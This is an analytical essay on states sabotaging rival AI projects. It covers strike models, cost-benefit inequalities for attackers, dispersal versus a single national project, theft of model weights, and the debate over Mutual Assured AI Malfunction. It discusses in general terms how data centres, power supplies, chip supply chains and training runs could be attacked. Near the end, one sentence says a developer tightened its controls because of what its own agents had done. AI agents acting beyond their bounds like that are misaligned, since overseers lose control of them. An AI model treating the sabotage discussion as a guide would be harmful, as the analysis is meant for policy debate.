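A slower version of the same argument does not depend on automated research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Attacks on the largest sites would then achieve less each year. So far, however, developers have built larger sites, and the strike model assumes that most chips will remain concentrated in a few dozen places.

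The strike model includes only attacks on compute and chip production. A developer that loses experienced engineers may still have the code for its next model but nobody who knows why earlier versions failed. Covert attacks have targeted scientists in the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes, so a state might also target an AI developer's staff. Automated research would make a developer less dependent on people but more dependent on the chips that run the AI researchers.

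Algorithms are harder to destroy than staff or chips, because a company can keep copies in many places. But after an intrusion, the company may have to check its code and experimental results before relying on them again. The strike model does not include this loss of trust or estimate the effect of cyberattacks.

The IAPS analysis lists energy infrastructure among the possible targets of an attack meant to stop an ASI project. A data centre cannot run without electricity, even if every chip survives. The delay would depend on how quickly the operator could repair or replace the supply, which varies greatly between sites. Some large electrical equipment can take a year or more to replace.

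The strike model assumes that the defender keeps racing no matter what. This makes the technical delay easier to calculate, but an attack might also lead to negotiations or convince a government that the project is too dangerous to continue. The delay could then last as long as the political agreement did. The author thinks it is more likely that frontier projects would move into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control.

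Some of these omissions make the estimated delay too short and others make it too long, so the three-year figure deserves much less confidence than the comparison between targets. The paper's most reliable finding is that losing existing data centres matters less than losing the supply of new chips, as long as the country can pay for new data centres and has time to build them.

### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

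In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies responding to a developing crisis. Abecassis writes that in his experience with two exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides continued to make progress, but more slowly.

He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even unrestricted physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls this "a limited sample" and does not say how many games he has seen.

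The exercises are better evidence of how people behave than of how well sabotage works. They suggest that players who can attack in secret often do, and that the victims tend to continue. But the damage from each attack depends on the rules or the organisers' judgement. If sabotage counts only as a temporary setback, it will slow progress in every game but never stop it.

Even low-level sabotage could matter if it never stopped. A project that needs 24 months at full speed takes 30 months if sabotage slows it by a fifth. That delay is enough to eliminate a six-month lead over a rival that works undisturbed. If both sides lose a fifth of their speed, the lead grows from six months to seven and a half.

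### What carries over from nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes outside a wider bombing campaign are rare. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three up to 2011: Vemork, Osirak and the Israeli attack on an alleged Syrian reactor in 2007. She proposes that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that is just starting may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its leaders are likely to want to because it has already invested so much, so an attack may even speed up its work.

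Leading AI developers are at the advanced end of this range. They have trained many models and would know how to repeat a lost run. Their recovery from a loss of hardware is less certain, because few countries can make advanced chips. An American developer may know how to train its next model but be unable to replace its chips if the factories in Taiwan are gone. The United States would then resemble Germany after it lost Vemork.

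Iraq's response may carry over to AI as well. After the attack on Osirak, it spent more on its nuclear programme and hid it better. The strike model paper predicts something similar for AI, with more government control and more dispersed sites. The Belfer Center brief warns that an attack can create a false sense of security abroad while the programme continues underground. An attacker might therefore overestimate the delay if the developer has moved its work to places that are harder to observe.

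Hiding a large AI project would be difficult because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Hendrycks compares high-end chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he argues that powerful states will want others to know where these chips are, just as the United States has an interest in Russia knowing where its fissile material is. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers.

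When the ferry carrying heavy water from Vemork sank, the heavy water on board was lost, and producing more would have taken months. Model weights can be copied, so a developer that has stored a copy at another site would still have them after an attack.

Copying also helps thieves. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. A state that steals a model's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry fell behind. If the developer's site later burned down, the thief would still have the model.

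A developer that has lost most of its chips can also keep running its existing models on the rest. If those models are good enough to do AI research, they can help design the next training run while the country rebuilds its data centres. Enriched uranium cannot help a nuclear programme recover in this way, so an AI project may recover faster than past delays to nuclear programmes suggest.

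## When does a project's structure invite sabotage?

A rival has less reason to attack a developer that can recover quickly. The most tempting target is a project that depends on one visible site and is about to finish something the rival fears. Spreading the work over many sites makes a small attack less useful, but a rival that is frightened enough may respond with a larger or earlier attack.

### The rival's decision

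A rival that weighs gains against costs will attack if:

p × d × v > c + r

Here p is the chance of success, d is the delay in months, and v is what each month of delay is worth to the rival. On the other side, c is the cost of the operation and r is the harm retaliation would do multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a project depends on one site that takes six months to replace, and each month of delay is worth 10 units to a rival, measured in money or anything else the rival cares about. With a 0.8 chance of success, the rival's expected gain from sabotage is 0.8 × 6 × 10 = 48 units. If the operation uses 5 units and the rival expects to lose 30 to retaliation, it attacks because the expected gain exceeds the total of 35.

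If the developer instead has ten sites, any one of which could carry on the work alone without delay, the rival has to disable all ten. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the expected gain falls to 6.4 units. Three sites would already be enough to make the attack not worthwhile.

This makes dispersal look better than it is, because few developers keep nine sites in reserve. If all ten are doing useful work, losing one for six months removes a tenth of the project's capacity for that time, a delay of about 18 days. The table uses an assumed cost of 50 units for ten attacks and a higher expected retaliation of 60, because a large campaign is harder to deny.

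| Attack | Expected delay | Gain | Cost plus retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indispensable site | 4.8 months | 48 | 35 |
| Ten sites, any one of which is enough | 0.6 months | 6.4 | 110 |
| One of ten working sites | 0.5 months | 4.8 | 35 |
| All of ten working sites | 4.8 months | 48 | 110 |

Attacking all ten working sites causes the same expected delay as attacking the single one, but costs three times as much. The rival would attack the single site if a month of delay were worth more than about 7 units, and the ten sites only if it were worth more than about 23. Dispersal therefore prevents an attack between those values, but above 23 units the developer faces ten strikes instead of one.

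The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, which could let a single operation disable all ten sites.

Real attacks may be very cheap. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that a former special forces operator inspected a large AI data centre and thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Protection would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Neither man is named and the details are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

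Where the cost of an attack hardly matters, fear of retaliation is the main thing holding a rival back. Harris and Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, therefore recommend enough protection to make attacks attributable, even if it cannot stop all of them. A rival that expected to remain anonymous might find it worthwhile to attack even one of ten sites, and then attack again. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, question how long this could continue, because each attack exploits a weakness that the victim may then repair.

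*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar formula for a nuclear first strike. A state strikes if the prize is worth more than:

(cost + (1 − p) × damage) ÷ p

If a strike has a cost of 5 and retaliation does damage of 100, the prize has to exceed about 31 units when the chance of success is 0.8, and about 880 when it is 0.11. In this formula the attacker suffers damage only if the strike fails, because a successful strike destroys the other side's weapons. Sabotaging a data centre leaves those weapons intact, so even a successful saboteur has to fear retaliation.

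### What a month of delay is worth

The value of delay depends on what the rival believes. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival of the United States may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

If the rival thinks each of these is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A month of delay that would be worth 80 units if the threat were certain is then worth 10, enough to justify attacking one indispensable site but not ten. If the rival instead thinks each is 80 per cent likely, a month is worth about 41 units, and the rival would attack all ten.

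Changes in a rival's fears can therefore matter more than the number of sites. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower those fears with credible promises of restraint. But a rival may put little trust in a promise made now once the United States could break it without serious consequences. Leaving AI development to private companies may not reassure a rival either. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

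The country in the lead may also be the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a monopoly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. If they are right, second-placed developers have as much reason to protect themselves as the leader.

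### Attack early or wait?

A rival can do more damage by attacking early, because the project has yet to install most of its chips and find out which methods work. But at that stage the rival knows less about where the project is heading. The rival has better evidence later, but by then an attack cannot make researchers forget what they have learned or erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

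Suppose a rival can attack two years before an expected breakthrough and delay it by 36 months, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project is dangerous. Three months before the breakthrough, it would be 80 per cent sure but could cause a delay of only nine months. Either attack would prevent an average of 7.2 months of dangerous progress. But the early attack has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a harmless project and provoking needless retaliation. If the rival waits, the breakthrough may arrive before it attacks.

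A visible flagship run makes it harder for a rival to delay an attack. If the rival can see a huge cluster start work and estimate when it will finish, it knows roughly how long it has to act. Once the run is complete, the developer can copy the model to other sites, and destroying the cluster no longer eliminates it. The pressure to attack is therefore greatest shortly before completion, when the rival might also use weaknesses it has found but not yet exploited. Good off-site checkpoints reduce this pressure because an attack would destroy less progress.

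Hardening a site can also give a rival a deadline for attacking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, so a state seeking a monopoly might bury its data centres. If moving the single site underground cut the chance of a successful attack from 0.8 to 0.3, the expected gain from attacking would fall from 48 units to 18, below the cost of 35. A rival that saw the bunker under construction would have to attack before it was finished or not attack at all.

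If a developer improves its models every few weeks through many separate runs, no single completion date matters much, so a rival has no deadline for sabotage. A rival that waits a month faces another month of progress and can reconsider then. The runs may also be harder to detect in time to stop them. Barnett and Scher expect large pre-training runs to be relatively easy to sabotage, but think states could struggle to detect and prevent a dangerous advance that needs only a little post-training of an existing model.

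But a rival may use such a deadline to decide when to worry. Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence requires red lines that both sides understand and can monitor. They add that a state must be able to detect and stop dangerous work within the breakout time, which is how long its rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Gradual progress from many small runs may never cross an obvious line. A rival might then do nothing if it is cautious, or attack at an arbitrary point if it is frightened.

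The chance to steal a project's work gives a rival another reason to wait before sabotaging it. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might let an American company get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, covertly sabotage the company's further work and have Chinese companies finish building it. Some of the security specialists they interviewed consider this the most likely outcome on the current course.

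Monolithic development suits this plan because the thief can take nearly everything from one project and then delay that project with one attack. A thief who stole one specialist model from a diversified developer would have less to work with, though stealing the common base model might be almost as useful as stealing a monolithic one. The thief would also need enough chips to finish the training. These are predictions by unnamed interviewees, and no public case shows a state carrying out the whole plan.

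### Dispersal can move the attack elsewhere

A developer can spread its work across ten buildings and still depend on the same chip factories, power grid, software and senior staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that insiders might tamper with data, model weights or chip plants, and that hackers could quietly degrade a training run or openly disrupt cooling systems and nearby power stations. In an extreme case, they add, a state might threaten something unrelated to AI.

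If dispersal makes the data centres less attractive targets, some of these alternatives become relatively more attractive. Chip production is the more damaging target in the strike model, but a rival would have to act against it before the project had most of its chips, and would therefore be acting on weaker evidence.

Shared equipment is another weak point, because a developer that opens ten sites with the same equipment gives a compromised supplier access to all ten. Harris and Harris write that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and keep working when the server is off. Chinese manufacturers make parts found in most electrical substations, and some data centre components have no supplier outside China.

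A supplier country can also delay a project without attacking it. Harris and Harris expect China to send transformers and generators to its own projects first and to explain the longer waits as ordinary supply problems. An American developer could hardly retaliate against a late delivery. More sites would make this worse because they would need more transformers.

The links between sites are also a target. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that connections between distant campuses would be too vulnerable for a superintelligence project, even over dedicated fibre. DiLoCo makes a run less vulnerable to a cut cable, but it does not stop a spy from reading the updates. The developer would still have to encrypt and monitor the links.

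The number of sites does matter if a rival wants to attack the sites themselves. One of the RAND critics of MAIM argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even hitting the several dozen targets in the strike model would be a major act of war. Dispersal could deter such an attack by making it less likely to succeed, but it would protect less against covert sabotage of something that all the sites share.

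The attacks on Yandex show that having several sites does not always discourage an attacker. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, so additional strikes probably added little to the retaliation Ukraine could expect. A state at peace would have much more to lose by attacking several sites instead of one.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the AI race or restrict it. This is a better response to displacement than only adding data centres, because it can include the suppliers and power systems that every developer depends on. But it is also much more expensive, and no single company can do it.

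### When rivals cannot see clearly

Dispersal also makes a project harder to watch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this could lead states to launch attacks they would not have launched with better information.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but counting them may reveal little about algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developer had achieved so much with comparatively modest resources. Progress can also be sudden, leaving a rival little time to interpret what it sees. If the work is spread over many companies and sites, intelligence services have to divide their attention. More spying may not reassure anyone, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival cannot easily tell which the agent is doing.

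AI Frontiers describes two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design and discover too late that China had taken the lead. Because missing a real threat could be catastrophic, each side may prefer to attack on weak evidence. Each knows the other is thinking the same way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

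More projects mean more chances for a false alarm. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given harmless project is dangerous, then with ten such projects it has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of making at least one such mistake each year, assuming the mistakes are independent. Each of the ten may look less threatening than one giant project would, which should lower the error rate, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent per project to cancel the effect.

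Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has compromised its systems.

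Patell and Guest are more hopeful about uncertainty, since a rival that doubts the danger has less reason to start a war. The two arguments are compatible if much depends on what a state assumes when it lacks evidence. A state is more likely to attack a project it cannot see clearly if it assumes the worst than if it gives its rival the benefit of the doubt, and secrecy or disinformation gives it good reason to be suspicious.

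The observability problem is less severe for the largest runs than AI Frontiers suggests, because those runs still need huge sites that are hard to hide. It is more serious for post-training and algorithmic research, which a developer can spread over ordinary-looking clusters. Barnett and Scher propose monitoring agreements and cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries flew reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. A diversified developer could use such an agreement to show a rival what its many smaller projects are doing, though inspectors would also learn where those projects are.

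### One national project or several companies?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it unclear whether a government would improve security by merging its country's leading AI projects into one. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best protection. It might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, leaving it less time to prepare. If it became very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

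Forethought is mainly concerned with the theft of model weights. The comparison is different for sabotage, because a thief needs to succeed against only one leading developer, while a saboteur who wants to stop all progress has to succeed against all of them.

Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of stealing from each of five equally advanced companies and an 80 per cent chance of disabling each. Suppose also that a national project would have better guards but face stronger attackers, and that these effects cancel out.

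| Structure | Chance that a thief gets a leading model | Chance that a saboteur stops all leading work |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 83% | 33% |
| One national project | 30% | 80% |

The national project is much safer from theft than the five companies but much more exposed to sabotage. To be as hard to sabotage as they are, it would need guards who could reduce the attacker's chance of success from 80 to 33 per cent. However, companies are seldom equally advanced. If only two were close to a breakthrough, a saboteur could concentrate on those and would have a 64 per cent chance of stopping both.

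Harris and Harris argue for a secured project with government backing. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, data centre builders and AI researchers, and concluded that current American laboratories are almost certainly compromised by Chinese intelligence. In their view, ordinary data centres can't be upgraded to the necessary standard, so the project would need a new site, preferably far from cities, with screened staff and secure supplies. It would also need its own counterintelligence operations.

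They accept that such a project would attract sabotage, and everyone they asked agreed that its electricity use would make it impossible to hide. But they think sabotage is just as likely if private companies continue on their own, because a rival will react to approaching superintelligence whoever is building it. The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo gives this some support. Forethought suggests that centralisation could provoke China, perhaps into blockading Taiwan. That is also plausible, because an openly declared national project would remove much of a rival's doubt about who would control the result.

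Barnett and Scher judge the risk of war to be high for an American national project and medium if the government leaves development largely to companies. They oppose both arrangements because they favour an internationally coordinated halt. They also ask whether states have ever sabotaged private companies. The strikes on Amazon and Yandex in 2026 showed that states will attack private data centres, at least during a war.

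The weakest part of the Gladstone proposal is its recommendation that the United States actively delay China's progress. If China already expects American sabotage, the threat of retaliation deters it less, because it would suffer part of the punishment whether or not it attacked. In the inequality, the expected retaliation r includes only the additional harm that an attack would bring. Harris and Harris reply that developing superintelligence would probably provoke China anyway. This is a reason to prepare for Chinese sabotage, but it does not show that the United States would be safer if it began sabotaging China.

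The analysis also contains a good argument for having more than one secure site. If an attacker disables the project's only fortified data centre, the project has to stop or continue somewhere less secure, where the weights are easier to steal. The attacker may gain either way. A backup site therefore needs the same protection as the main one, which makes a national project considerably more expensive than one with a single fortified site.

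A government can protect companies without merging them. Forethought suggests that it could provide strong security for several projects or require them to meet high standards. This would keep the advantage of having several targets and reduce the risk that the least careful company loses its model. Forethought tentatively prefers several projects, but mainly because of the danger of concentrating power, and much less because of security.

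### What a rival company could gain

A company has less to gain from sabotage than a state that fears for its survival. While a competitor's model was delayed, the company might win customers, recruit the competitor's frustrated staff or get more time to finish its own model. But in a market with several developers, the others would benefit too. If a three-month delay drove away $1 billion of business and the saboteur won a quarter of it, the gain would be $250 million. With a 50% chance of success, the expected gain would be $125 million, which is small compared with the risk of criminal charges, lawsuits and the loss of the saboteur's own customers.

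Diversified development makes sabotage even less attractive to a company, because the victim can release another model or bring forward a cheaper one. A small competitor that depends on one flagship model is more vulnerable, especially if it needs a successful release to raise money.

Stealing a competitor's methods usually makes more commercial sense than sabotage, since the thief gets something useful even if other companies also benefit from the victim's trouble. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. A company planning such a theft would have good reason not to sabotage its victim, because a failed training run might prompt an investigation that exposed the theft.

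## Is rivalry safer if AI projects stay easy to disrupt?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivalry is safer if AI projects stay easy to disrupt. In March 2025 they set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the United States and China would each leave their AI projects open to sabotage so that neither could race to superintelligence unopposed. Most published responses express doubt that this would work. Some critics would instead disperse AI projects and make them harder to spy on, corrupt or destroy.

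### A forecast and a piece of advice

MAIM starts from the forecast that states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because they would fear for their survival. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that such sabotage is feasible today, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

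Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect MAIM to become the default, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, but they also want the United States to make its own threat of sabotage clear. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters to a developer because the forecast could be right even if the advice is wrong. A company that expects sabotage whatever it does has an obvious reason to protect itself.

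The advice is for states to build data centres in remote places, away from military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They would allow inspections and use technology that verifies where chips are. They would also agree on an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. A state that objected to a rival's project would start at the bottom, giving the rival a chance to back down. States would also avoid hardening their projects so drastically that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

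Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS, a think tank, lists a more surprising measure for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Developers would forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out the most capable states, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it without missiles.

The strikes on Yandex support the advice about remote sites, since they also interrupted payments and taxi bookings. Strikes on a data centre used only for AI research would have caused far less public disruption. But a rival would then fear less retaliation, which makes an attack more attractive. Remote sites could therefore lead to more attacks, each with a lower risk of war.

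### Why this reverses nuclear theory

In the nuclear theory of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), protected weapons keep the peace because neither side gains by striking first if the other can still destroy it with missiles hidden in submarines. Exposed missiles are dangerous because their owner may feel it has to launch them early or lose them. MAIM instead treats the exposure of AI projects as stabilising. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

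The reversal makes more sense if an AI project is compared to an undefended city rather than a nuclear missile. The missile carries out the threat, whereas the city and the AI project are targets. Nuclear theory also included a case for leaving cities exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that could protect its cities might be less afraid to start a war.

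But an AI project, unlike a city, might become a weapon if nobody attacks it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could block any attack. The rivals would lose the threat of attack just when they needed it most, so they would have to strike before the project was complete or give up the option, which is the same pressure that exposed missiles create.

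Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, an identifiable attacker and a retaliatory force that survives a first strike. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and that the other three are uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not need a surviving retaliatory force. It also does not need an identifiable attacker, because a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would destroy it. Their argument addresses some of the seven points, but not red lines, the visibility of AI progress or the doubt about whether sabotage would succeed.

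They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a better comparison. This is awkward for their case, since attacks on a nuclear programme can drive it into hiding, as Iraq's response to the bombing of Osirak showed.

### Is the threat of delay enough?

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis thinks the penalty is too weak given what is at stake. A state has an extremely strong motive to continue if it believes that its own superintelligence would bring permanent security and that a rival's would mean subjugation. Sabotage offers deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, but Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay the project, partly because developers can roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

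Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or continues and suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

A simple inequality shows what a threat would have to achieve. A state that weighs only expected gains and costs will race if:

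(1 − s) × G > K + s × P

Here s is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, G is the value of success, K is the cost of the project, and P is any further punishment that accompanies the sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100 units, the project costs 10, and there is no further punishment. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 20 units, which exceeds the cost, so the state races. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it.

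Adding a punishment of 20 units raises the right-hand side to 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, and the state stops. For this reason, Abecassis expects MAIM to depend on punishment, with threats against targets unrelated to AI. He considers that much more dangerous than denial, because it makes a wider conflict more likely.

He also suggests that a weaker threat might be enough, because governments are often averse to risk. A government facing a high chance of losing a huge investment might hold back even if the calculation slightly favoured racing. But fear of coming second could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

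Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone permanently. States could threaten sabotage over especially risky methods, above all what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A developer might then choose a slower method. If it carried on, it would have to divert money from research to hardening against sabotage. Other states would also learn a good deal about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

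Hardening also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which weakens the argument about spending. If it raises the cost of the project in the example from 10 to 25 units and cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 50 per cent, the expected net gain from racing rises from 10 units to 25. Hardening discourages a racer only if it is slow or expensive for the protection it gives. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that it is, at least in the near term. The estimates by Harris and Harris are mixed, because protection against one kind of attack is cheap but full security requires a new site.

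Delay is also more useful to some people than to others. *Against racing to AGI* argues that even temporary deterrence could give researchers time to make AI systems safer and governments time to prepare. A two-year delay would be a success for that purpose, but a failure for a state that wanted to prevent a rival from ever building superintelligence.

A rival may also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to support their own argument, because it has apparently helped protect the American power grid without specifying exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. If the policy works as well as they suggest,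 it could also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### Do red lines have to be exact?

Critics most often complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, and Abecassis finds that this line would be hard to move earlier. A general model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if its developer did not intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and post-training can add skills after an evaluation. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from outside.

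He also considers the proposal for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors the threatening state may not know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work with vague limits, just as laws that require people to behave "reasonably" still constrain them. States could begin with a rough limit and refine it through talks. If talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that a developer had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first and agree on inspections later, so deterrence could start before inspections if espionage is good enough. They also dispute the claim that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, because most projections give months to years. If that still left too little time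 to react, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

They are right that deterrence does not need an exact threshold, but their examples mostly concern acts that everyone can recognise afterwards. The operator of a power grid knows when it has failed, whereas a developer may not realise that it has crossed a limit on AI research, particularly if the limit is vague.

Small, secret acts of sabotage are the safest place to start on the escalation ladder, but they are also the worst way to send a message. The victim may mistake silent corruption in a training run for a hardware fault or not notice it at all. The attacker can explain what it did, but then the operation is no longer covert and the victim may feel obliged to respond.

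Abecassis would put the limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or on how much computing power a developer may gather in data centres. Other states could monitor these more easily and would have more time to act. But everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. A limit on large clusters would also give developers a reason to split a run between many small sites, the kind of evasion that Rahman simulated.

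Abecassis also asks why states have not already threatened or sabotaged AI projects to stop progress, beyond restricting exports. If developers are as vulnerable and the stakes as high as MAIM assumes, one might expect some open threats by now. Perhaps governments do not yet believe that superintelligence is close, or prefer to keep their preparations secret. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is safe to assume that intelligence services are already spying on rival projects and preparing ways to disrupt them, since that is their job even when much less is at stake.

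### Would MAIM provoke attacks too early?

Mazarr fears that a state could misread the evidence and attack a harmless project, a situation he and his RAND colleagues have called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information would push states towards early attacks, but they blame the AI race for this danger. They argue that the observability problem described in AI Frontiers would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. They suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce these pressures.

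This argument is more persuasive about the suspicion than about the threat. A state that threatens to sabotage a project on short notice has to prepare, perhaps by gaining access to the rival's networks months in advance. The rival may then discover the intruders and be unable to tell whether the sabotage has begun. These preparations would therefore raise the risk of a mistaken attack, which inspections would lower. Adopting only MAIM's threat of sabotage could easily be worse than doing nothing.

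The two sides also disagree about how AI will progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries would still have to be tested, and new weapons would still have to be manufactured. No country would therefore gain complete dominance at a single moment, so its rivals would have no deadline for an attack. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

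Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. A three-month lead matters little if AI systems improve by a tenth in that time, but a great deal if they become ten times as capable. MAIM is mostly unnecessary if Mazarr is right about the pace of progress, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, his assurance that nobody will need to strike no longer holds.

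### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* describes how MAIM could become more dangerous as developers improve their security. Important AI projects will probably be much better protected than they are today, and they may be able to use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Better guards and surveillance could also make covert physical sabotage impractical. A rival that still wanted to stop a project could then do so only with missiles.

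This could happen even if some cyberattacks still worked. A rival needs an attack that does enough damage to the project it fears, and cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars between countries that are good at them. A weaker state might lose its covert options while a stronger one kept them.

The paper describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system at a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state considers firing at the site to keep its threat credible. Delaney adds that if China used its long-range missiles against American data centres, the United States apparently could not tell in advance that the warheads were conventional and might mistake the strike for a nuclear attack.

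So hardening could remove the safest forms of sabotage and leave the most dangerous ones, which is a strong argument against hardening too drastically. But developers will find this advice hard to follow because they have other reasons to improve their security. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls in 2026 mainly because of what its own agents had done.

Weak security also conflicts with another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposed strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A developer could in principle aim for security that stops criminals but not a leading intelligence service. That balance will be hard to maintain if AI makes criminals better at hacking.

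*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence and an unrestrained race would both raise the risk of nuclear war, and leaves open which would raise it more. It therefore does not reject deterrence, but it favors international cooperation, with agreed ways to verify and enforce limits on AI development.

### Delaney's 25 per cent

In his December 2025 review, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to prove accurate as a forecast. He assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, and divides the argument into three premises, each assuming the earlier ones hold.

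| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. They come from one researcher, who presents them as personal judgements.

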